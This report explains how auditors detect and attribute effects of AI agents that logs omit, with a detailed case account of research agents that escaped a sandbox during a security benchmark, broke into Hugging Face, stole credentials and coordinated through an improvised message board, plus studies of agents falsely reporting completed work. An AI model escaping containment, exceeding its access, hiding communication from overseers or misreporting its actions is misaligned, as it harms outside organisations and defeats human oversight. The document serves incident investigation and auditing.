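# Auditing AI systems for effects their records do not explain

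## What an audit of effects compares

An audit of effects examines what an AI system changed and how far the available records explain those changes. AI systems now delete files, send messages and make payments for companies and private users, often without a person watching each step. If a folder vanishes, or a customer receives an email that nobody remembers approving, somebody has to find out whether the system was responsible. An auditor naturally starts with the log, but it can be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor also checks the folder, the mailbox and whatever else the system could reach.

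In this report, the environment is everything outside the AI system that it can change, including files, networks, other organisations, markets and people. An effect is a difference between what happened in the environment and what would have happened without the system or its action. A record is any account of what the system did, including logs and the system's own reports. Documentation is a statement by the developer or operator of what the system should do and what they know it does. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and holds its records. An unaccounted effect is one that neither the records nor the documentation would lead a reader to expect. For example, if the manual warns that the system deletes duplicates, the deletion of a duplicate is accounted for even if it is missing from the log.

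### Agents, tools and transcripts

Most of the difficulty comes from AI agents, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. A typical agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The model acts through tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. Other software, called the harness or scaffolding, passes inputs to the model, carries out its requests to use tools and returns the results.

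Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The model writes a request to search the timetable, the harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model writes its next request based on them. This loop continues until some condition stops it. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a run can take from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The transcript is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and tool outputs from one run. The chain of thought is the reasoning in the transcript, which the model writes before it acts or answers.

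An agent can report success at the end of a transcript even when the task has failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the same flight example. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An auditor therefore needs to check the database as well as the message.

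### Two lists

In its simplest form, the audit compares a list of the effects the auditor has found in the environment with a list of the effects the records imply. The auditor checks each list against the other, item by item.

Financial auditors have long checked records against outside sources. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the distinction in the auditing standard ISA 315 between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). An auditor tests completeness by looking in the log for each item from an outside source, and tests occurrence by looking for outside evidence of each item in the log.

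One kind of mismatch is an effect without a record. Zhao constructed a teaching case in which a company's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log has a valid digital signature, but a signature authenticates only the entries that are there. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves open who sent the email until another record settles it.

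The opposite mismatch is a recorded action that never happened. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, describes a task in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. The agent used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An auditor who searched the mailbox only for unexplained changes would have missed the false report, because the reported deletions had not happened.

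Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, writes the comparison in formal terms. Let D be the collection of real changes that the agent caused, and S the collection of changes that the log lists as successful. Each item consists of a type of action and its target, and repeats count separately, so two emails to one address need two log entries. Then:

- D \ S, the items in D that S lacks, are changes without a record.
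- S \ D, the items in S that D lacks, are records without a change.

An action on the wrong target leaves a remainder in both S and D. If the log lists an edit to file A but the agent edited file B, then A is left over in S and B is left over in D. An action that fails halfway can also leave a remainder in D, because it is logged as a failure and does not count towards S, but the half-finished change is still on the disk.

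Metere acknowledges that the scheme misses an agent that copies out confidential information without altering anything, because D and S remain equal. The absence of a log entry is also hard to interpret. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring how many phases of a run a log covers does not by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred without a record. The paper suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and treats the problem as open.

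### Four ways a gap arises

Sometimes an effect has no record because nothing logged the action that caused it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves checkpoints of a user's files so that the user can undo its edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checkpoints cover edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). They also usually omit edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. Anyone who treated the checkpoints as a full list of changes could therefore find changes on the disk that are missing from the list. Anthropic does not offer the checkpoints for that purpose and advises users to keep a permanent history with other software.

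In that case the documentation discloses the omission, but operators may also be unaware that a log omits something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* concerns a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that reportedly let users read and summarise files without an audit log entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed it on 17 August 2025.

Other actions are logged, but nobody reads the entries. This is likely with agents because they produce so many records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) observes that one agent may generate dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of others run at the same time. Its design sends only selected actions to an AI reviewer and leaves the rest in the log unexamined. The effect of an unread action is not strictly unaccounted, since anyone who read the log would have expected it. It may surprise the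 operator just as much, but better logging would not have helped.

A log entry can also be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented the actions it had performed. One user asked for changes to 15 files and later found that one lacked a working update, although the agent had reported otherwise. These are complaints, so the percentage does not measure how often agents misreport in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding sessions. The share of all sessions that contained inaccurate self-reporting could be much smaller.

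False entries are often partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". Every step had happened, but "Done" was false because the agent had uploaded to the wrong place, and the work never reached the request to include it in the project. An entry can also be false without any intention to deceive. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted one harness with a seal against tampering with its record, then deliberately made the harness omit or invent passages as it wrote. The seal still passed verification in all 28 runs. A reader of such a record might blame the model for something the logging software did.

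The remaining kind of gap can exist even when every entry is present, true and read, because an effect can come from many actions together. For example, a log might correctly list ten thousand small purchases but omit the price rise they caused together. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, therefore treats the sequence of actions as the unit of harm. A line-by-line comparison will miss such an effect, so the auditor has to add up the entries and look for changes in totals, prices or habits.

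In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount OpenAI's hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. The developer made these changes, whereas the lawn example concerns many actions by the system's users or by the system itself. The case still shows why approving each part separately may not be enough.

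### What would have happened otherwise

The definition of an effect refers to something that nobody can look up, namely what would have happened without the system. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the system acts and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The causal effect is the difference:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces the idea with two imaginary heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, his outcome is Y(1) = 1 with the transplant and Y(0) = 0 without it, so the effect is 1. Hera also receives a transplant, but she lives and would have lived without it. Both of her potential outcomes are 0, so the transplant has no effect on her survival.

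In a real hospital nobody would have the second number, because once Zeus has had the operation, his outcome without it cannot occur. *Causal Inference* by Imbens and Rubin (2010), a different text with the same title, explains that the outcomes are called "potential" because only one of them will ever occur, the one that belongs to the action taken. An auditor likewise sees only Y(1) on the disk and has to estimate Y(0) from a backup, a comparable day or a repeat of the run under other conditions.

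The auditor also needs to specify what "without the system" means. It could mean that the work is left undone or that a clerk does it by hand, and the choice of baseline can change the size of the effect. If two agents work in the same folder, the auditor must also state what the other agent was doing. An effect may also be the absence of something. If an agent moves a template and the nightly report does not appear as a result, then Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1, and a search for new files will not reveal the effect.

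An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individuals. In the textbook's imaginary family of 20, ten people would die if all of them had a transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

The usual obstacle to estimating Y(0) is a confounder, a factor that influences both the system's use and the outcome, and so can be mistaken for an effect of the system. Suppose an office runs its agent only at the end of the month, when staff are busiest. Staff change 30 files on a busy night and 4 on a quiet one, and the agent adds 12. The auditor sees 42 changes on nights with the agent and 4 on nights without it. The apparent effect is 38 changes, but the agent caused only 12, and the other 26 come from staff being busier at the end of the month.

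An intervention can separate the two by deliberately changing one factor, and leaving the others alone, to see what depends on it. The office could toss a coin each night to decide whether to run the agent. Busy nights would then be about as common with the agent as without it, and over many nights the difference between the averages would approach 12. That difference describes what the agent tends to do, but finding what caused a particular event can require further tests of actual cause, for instance when two causes were present and either would have been sufficient.

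### Forty changes in the log, forty-six on the disk

In an invented example, an office agent spends a night renaming invoices in a shared folder. Its log lists 40 file changes. The auditor compares the disk as it was the next morning with a copy from the evening before and finds 46 changed files.

The auditor matches the files individually instead of just subtracting 40 from 46, because the totals could hide errors in both directions. If two of the logged changes had never reached the disk, only 38 would match, and there would be eight unlogged changes instead of six. Here all 40 entries correspond to real changes, so six changes are unlogged.

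The table gives the full story, including the column for Y(0) that a real auditor would have to estimate.

| Changed files (invented) | Who or what changed them | Y(1): changes with the agent | Y(0): changes without the agent | Effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 invoices in the log | The agent, with its editing tool | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 other invoices | The agent, with a shell command | 3 | 0 | 3 |
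| Budget spreadsheet | An accountant, repairing a link that the renaming had broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup index | The nightly backup program | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holiday rota | A colleague working late | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 46 | 2 | 44 |

Of the six changes, the agent made only the three to the invoices. The backup index and the rota would have changed anyway, so those changes are not effects of the agent. The accountant changed the spreadsheet, but would have had no reason to if the agent had left the invoices alone, so that change is an effect of the agent. A search for files that the agent's account had touched would miss it. If staff shared the account, the search could also include files that only they had changed, as in Zhao's case of the fourth email.

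That leaves four effects that the log does not record. The documentation may still account for some of them. If the manual explains that the agent sometimes renames invoices by shell command, a reader could have expected three of the four.

The auditor then asks how the three invoices changed. In this office the log records only edits made with the editing tool, and the shell command changed the invoices without using that tool. Any shell command on an earlier night could also have changed files without a log entry, so the auditor now has a reason to check older backups.

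It is harder to establish why the agent used the shell. The editing tool may have rejected those three files because they were too large. The user may have asked for "all invoices" and forgotten that the folder held some that should keep their names. Or the agent may have learned in training to prefer the fastest method. The chain of thought might mention one of these reasons, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused the action. The auditor could get better evidence by restoring the folder on a separate machine, raising the editing tool's size limit, changing nothing else, and running the agent several times. If the agent regularly used the shell for those files under the old limit but stopped under the new one, the limit was part of the reason.

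## How an effect is traced back to an AI system

The auditor of the office folder knew from the start which agent to suspect. In other cases, the person who finds an effect does not know that an AI system caused it, and the operator is unaware of any effect outside the system. Someone then has to trace the change in the environment back to the system and, if possible, to the particular run.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents should have stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI first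 responded to the news by asking, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion. A language model sorts the signals from its security software, and several signals that fitted together revealed the attack. Hugging Face then had AI agents read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials (keys and tokens that give access to a system) that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained many attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

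When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was involved. The main model involved was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with its usual safeguards reduced. Hugging Face had suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or a downloadable model without restrictions. An investigator who checked only those two possibilities would not have traced the intrusion to OpenAI.

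On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had worked from a sandbox outside both companies. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left it open to the internet. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It compared them with its own platform's logs, recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped these into about 6,280 clusters.

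The number of actions is a poor measure of the size of the effect. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, observed that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. An auditor who counted deletion commands in the log would have reported deletions that never took place. There were far fewer confirmed effects than actions. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

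### What OpenAI knew, by date

According to the same technical report, OpenAI, the operator, gave its agents access to software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, some agents began using it to leave notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

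On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They had correctly identified the source within OpenAI's own systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although the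 responders to the June alert had already identified it. Each alert had led to an explanation and, in July, a repair, but nobody had connected the June alert with those in July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI also claims that the system it now uses to monitor its models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. If it is right, the relevant reasoning was in transcripts that nobody was reading.

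Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under 16 July, but his source is a conference talk, and the later technical report gives the 17th.) The contact did not reveal that the intruder had come from OpenAI, because OpenAI had asked only what data of its own the intruder might have taken. The public disclosure would not have helped much either. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had not published its indicators of compromise (the addresses, file names and similar traces that other organisations could use to recognise the same intruder).

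At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. OpenAI linked them to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The agents behind this alert were trying to gain control of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity was not part of the events that led to the breach. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the breach while investigating a different incident.

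### The match of 20 July

The agents had stored files in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of the service's users, whose credentials the agents had found in a public archive. OpenAI's responders preserved the files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials and disable the old ones.

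OpenAI had found credentials in its agents' files that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI's report says only that this overlap made it possible that the two companies were investigating one incident. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service (the name by which other computers address it) and the same account at Organization 1.

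These identifiers differ in what they can show. A stolen credential connects two sets of files, but anyone who obtains it can use it. The Organization 1 account had the same weakness because its password had been in a public archive. The hostname pointed to a particular operator. A stranger could have learned it, but had much less reason to have it than a password from a public page. The three together made a stronger case than any one of them. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

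Help Net Security's 20 July article still described the model as unknown. The companies found the connection four days after the public disclosure, and the decisive step was a request to replace some keys.

### Working back from the effect

Investigators must first preserve records that the suspected system does not control. Security staff also need to stop the damage, but deleting a malicious file or rebuilding a server can destroy the evidence. If OpenAI had simply emptied the account at Organization 1, it would have lost the credentials that led to the match. Records of the intrusion were in several places.

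| Where the record was | What it contained | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform | Logs of its own servers | What the intruder did there, and when |
| The outside sandbox | Logs of the agents' commands | Which commands lay behind those events |
| The Organization 1 account | Files that the agents had stored | Which credentials both companies had found |
| OpenAI's research systems | Evaluation transcripts and Artifactory's storage | Which runs and which models took part |

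An organisation with no part in the incident may also hold a copy of the evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a post by a security firm, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had left tools and stolen data. The firm's monitoring system listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription can still find them. Mint's *Not just Hugging Face, OpenAI says its rogue AI agent also accessed accounts across four online services* (2026) reports that the agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. Each of the four services might also hold logs, which an investigator has to request before the provider routinely deletes them.

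The investigator then extracts identifiers, which are details specific enough to recognise elsewhere, such as a credential, an account name, a hostname or the exact contents of a file. Common details, such as the programming language or cloud provider, are of little use because thousands of unrelated programs share them. An identifier is also weaker evidence if others could have obtained it. On 10 July an OpenAI agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where any other visitor could have found them.

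Matching requires somebody to compare the two lists, which usually belong to organisations that do not want to share them. A victim may hesitate to publish a hostname because doing so would warn the attacker, and an operator may not want to reveal which tests it runs. In this case it was enough for OpenAI to say which credentials it had found and for Hugging Face to say which ones it had already replaced.

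Timing provides a further check. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the recovered actions down by day:

| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions |
|---|---:|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The total matches the one in Hugging Face's animated replay of the intrusion. The peak on 11 July fits OpenAI's chronology, in which an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day. The security firm's copies also fit, since the first upload it recorded came 55 minutes later, at 17:01:52. This agreement is especially useful because the firm's own system recorded the upload times. OpenAI published its chronology a month after Hugging Face's, so the two companies' accounts may not be fully independent.

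Small disagreements also need an explanation. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first successful execution of code in the outside sandbox to 08:30. The agents may have spent those six hours on failed attempts, or the companies may have counted different events as the start. Both explanations are consistent with the match. But if Hugging Face had found the same intruder at work on 6 July, while OpenAI's cyber evaluations were suspended, the investigators would have had to look for another run or another author.

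### Ruling out other authors

Similar events traced to the same operator may belong to different incidents. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small web application on the platform. The operator, target and kind of credential were the same as in July, but OpenAI says this activity came from an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a connection with the intrusion Hugging Face disclosed. An investigator who searched for "OpenAI agents using Hugging Face tokens" would have treated the two as one incident.

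Agents are also difficult to tell apart. The summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction refers to "the agent", because the activity came through one sandbox and looked from the outside like the work of one intruder. OpenAI's records showed agents in many separate runs, using two different models. The internal research model was behind the main chain of events, but an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model, also ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Since any agent could pick up a credential from the board, the agent that had a credential was not necessarily the one that had stolen it.

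The same problem arose on 19 July, when a third model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. The keys linked the two episodes, but different models were responsible for each episode. Even a stored transcript can mislead. The security firm found a complete transcript of an agent's session in one of the public repositories, but it came from an earlier security evaluation, and the intruder had copied it from Hugging Face's servers. A reader who took it for a log of the intrusion would have attributed the evaluation's actions to the intruder.

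An outsider who has identified the operator must still rely on the operator's transcripts, which may be incomplete or untruthful, to identify the model and the run. Hugging Face could establish a great deal about what had happened on its own servers, but it had no comparable way to find out which of OpenAI's models had done it. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour independently.

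### Why a rare identifier outweighs a coincidence in time

Investigators can express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. This compares how probable the evidence would be if the suspected system was responsible with how probable it would be if somebody else was:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the suspect did it) / P(evidence if somebody else did it)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help to distinguish them. To update a judgement, the investigator multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio:

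new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company has suffered a breach and wonders whether a laboratory's AI agents were responsible. Many others could have done it, so the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the agents did. The numbers here are invented.

| Evidence (invented) | Probability if the laboratory's agents did it | Probability if somebody else did it | Likelihood ratio |
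|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The laboratory was running a security test at the time | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A credential from a public page appears in both investigations | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| The laboratory's internal hostname appears in the victim's logs | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6,000 |

The coincidence in time raises the odds only to 2 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.2%. If the laboratory's agents caused the effect, it must have been running a test at the time, but it runs such tests half the time anyway, so the coincidence would often occur even if the laboratory were innocent. The leaked credential alone would raise the odds to 12 to 1,000, still only about 1.2%.

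The hostname alone raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. It is strong evidence, even though guilty agents would leave it behind only 60% of the time, because other intruders would almost never leave it. If the hostname is missing, the laboratory is still far from cleared. Guilty agents would leave no hostname in 40% of cases and other intruders in nearly all, so the ratio of the two is about 0.4 and the odds fall by a little more than half.

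The result depends most on the figure of 0.0001, the chance that an unrelated intruder would leave the hostname, and this figure is the hardest to justify. If the hostname appears in some public software, that chance might be 1 in 100. The ratio then falls from 6,000 to 60, and the final probability from 86% to less than 6%. The investigator should therefore search for the identifier in public places before relying on it.

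The ratio also depends on who "somebody else" is. An intruder who attacked the victim from inside the laboratory's network might leave the hostname as often as the laboratory's own agents would. The ratio would then be 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the hostname would not help to tell them apart. The same is true of an attacker who planted the hostname to incriminate the laboratory, if they did so in 60% of cases. The investigator would need other evidence, such as a transcript in which an agent issues the commands that appear in the victim's log.

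Investigators can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if one piece does not make another more likely. Suppose two leaked credentials each have a ratio of 12, but both come from the same public page, and anyone who found one would have found the other. The second credential adds no evidence, so the combined ratio is 12, not 144. Investigators can also overstate the evidence by searching widely. If they compare 1,000 different identifiers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least one accidental match is nearly 10%. One match from such a search is much weaker evidence than a match on an identifier they chose beforehand.

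Timing can be strong evidence when it is precise. Half of all laboratories might be running a test in a given week, but few unrelated systems would send twenty commands at times that match, to the second, when the victim's server received them. The investigator has to correct for differences between the clocks before comparing these times.

### Who notices first, and how long it takes

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the effect first, within days, through its own security signals. The operator connected the effect to its agents nine days after they first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Three other cases from 2026 went differently.

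On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations. Axios mentions that this disclosure and a similar one by Meta followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and went back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest of them and the disclosure. In this case the public account came from the operator. An operator that starts from its own evaluation records already knows which AI system acted, and has to find the effects by searching those records for contact with outside systems. It can then warn the organisations concerned.

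The second case concerns the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance payments. The incident occurred in June, and the government received a report of it in September, two to four months later. Somebody may have noticed the incident much earlier than that. An auditor records the dates of the event, its discovery, its attribution and its notification separately, because a long delay suggests a need for better monitoring if it came before discovery and a problem with reporting if it came after.

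The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, all in just 10 of the runs. To count them this way, testers need a record of which run each action came from. They can also use that record to identify the run responsible, which Hugging Face could not do from its own logs.

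## How much the records leave out

An auditor who knows which run produced an effect may still not find the action that caused it. The log may have no entry for that action, or the entry may lack the detail needed to connect it to the effect. Even if the entry is complete and accurate, the auditor may overlook it among thousands of others.

### Coverage, fidelity and the search

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the records at all. Fidelity is the degree to which a recorded action carries enough true detail for somebody to reconstruct it. To keep the arithmetic simple, fidelity here means the share of recorded actions that pass this test. The success rate of the search is the share of those usable entries that the auditor recognises as important. Multiplying the three gives the auditor's overall chance:

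chance of finding an action = coverage × fidelity × success rate of the search

In this invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions that an auditor would want to know about.

| Stage (invented) | Rate | Actions left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent acts | | 1,000 |
| The log has an entry | Coverage: 90% | 900 |
| The entry has enough true detail | Fidelity: 80% | 720 |
| The auditor recognises the entry | Search: 25% | 180 |

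The auditor finds 18% of the actions. If the operator logged everything, coverage would rise by ten percentage points, to 100%, but the auditor would still find only 20% of the actions. Raising the success rate of the search by the same ten points would increase the share found to about 25%, because an extra point helps most where the rate is lowest.

Several actions often contribute to one effect. If there are five, and the auditor has an independent 18% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. The auditor may need all five to reconstruct the sequence, and the chance of finding them all is roughly 1 in 5,000. In practice the chances are seldom independent. If the agent took all five actions with a tool that the log does not cover, the auditor will find none of them there.

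An average rate can mislead for the same reason. The office agent in the earlier example changed 43 invoices and logged 40 of the changes. The log covered 93% of the changes overall, but none of those made by shell command. It is therefore safer to calculate coverage separately for each route the agent can use, especially if riskier actions tend to use the route with the poorest log.

### The Action Coverage Rate and Record Fidelity

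Nian and colleagues turn coverage and fidelity into formal metrics:

- Action Coverage Rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail / all relevant actions
- Record Fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed details that the record preserves / details needed)

Suppose a log records which database an agent called and when, but omits the query and the result. The action counts as covered, even though nobody can tell which customers' records the agent read. If reconstructing the action requires the tool, the time, the query and the result, the log has two of the four details, so the action scores 0.5 for fidelity.

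Record Fidelity cannot directly replace the 80% in the invented example, because it averages partial scores. If every entry has three of the four details, Record Fidelity is 0.75, but the auditor may be unable to fully reconstruct any action. The formula also counts a detail that is present even if it is false.

If a log omits even one detail, an auditor may be unable to check a rule, however many entries the log contains. For example, if a company requires human approval before its agent sends an external email, but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot check whether any email in it followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove the general result that an auditor cannot tell from a log whether an agent obeyed a rule if the rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry preserves.

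The Action Coverage Rate is hard to calculate in practice because its denominator includes actions that the log omits. An auditor needs another source to count them.

Nian and colleagues do not report either metric for any system. They do report a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Overall, 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses may make a record less trustworthy, but they do not show how many actions it leaves out. Scanners also raise false alarms. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automated sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

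The paper offers better evidence on how much recording slows a system. It reports a test of a program that checks every tool call before it runs and records the full request and output. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a weak reason for leaving actions unrecorded, at least when they pass through such a checkpoint.

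The researchers also tried to do without logs by hiding statistical marks in the text that each of several agents wrote. Under normal conditions, they could use the marks to attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%. Somebody has to build in the marks beforehand. They identify which agent wrote a passage, but that may not reveal what the agent did. The researchers acknowledge that they developed all the tools in these tests themselves.

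### Tracing a hundred messages

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion measured how much of the agents' activity appeared in the transcripts they had. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts and needed a list of actions from another source to compare them with.

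The list came from a message board that the agents had improvised in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service. They had left more than 70,000 messages and files there, which stayed in storage even if the transcript of the agent that wrote them was incomplete.

The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, written between 7 and 13 July. An AI analyst then searched every transcript for the action that produced each message. It found the action for 93 messages. For six others, it found the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript broke off too early or a reset had erased that part of the run. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

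Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. The higher figure helps an auditor judge whether some agents are missing altogether, while the lower one is more relevant when looking for a particular action.

The same method had earlier revealed a much larger gap. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could identify who wrote only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and identified who wrote 25% of them. After allowing for matches that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30%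 of the activity. It then searched for runs that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Without the messages as a check, the investigators could easily have mistaken a selection of striking transcripts for a nearly complete record.

The estimate applies only to the board, but agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside file-sharing services. OpenAI estimates that the board's storage held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents passed through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues considered this plausible but did not check it carefully. The copy of the board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service. Any message that an agent deleted before then could not have entered the sample. The investigators found attempts to delete messages but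 none that succeeded, and thought it unlikely that deletions had materially changed the copy.

### Lost steps, missing times and false entries

Each agent ran in a container, an isolated software environment that sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent steps from the transcript and its working memory, but its messages remained on the board. One agent's reasoning mentions messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

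Wijk and colleagues also estimated these losses without using the messages. They calculated from the timing and likely length of the resets that the records were missing 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3% to 4%. That range fits the result of the message tracing, but outsiders cannot check the adjustment because OpenAI redacted the reasons for it.

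The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its environment, for example by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. If a transcript shows 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 150, the method places step 125 at 14:05, even if one slow step took up most of those ten minutes.

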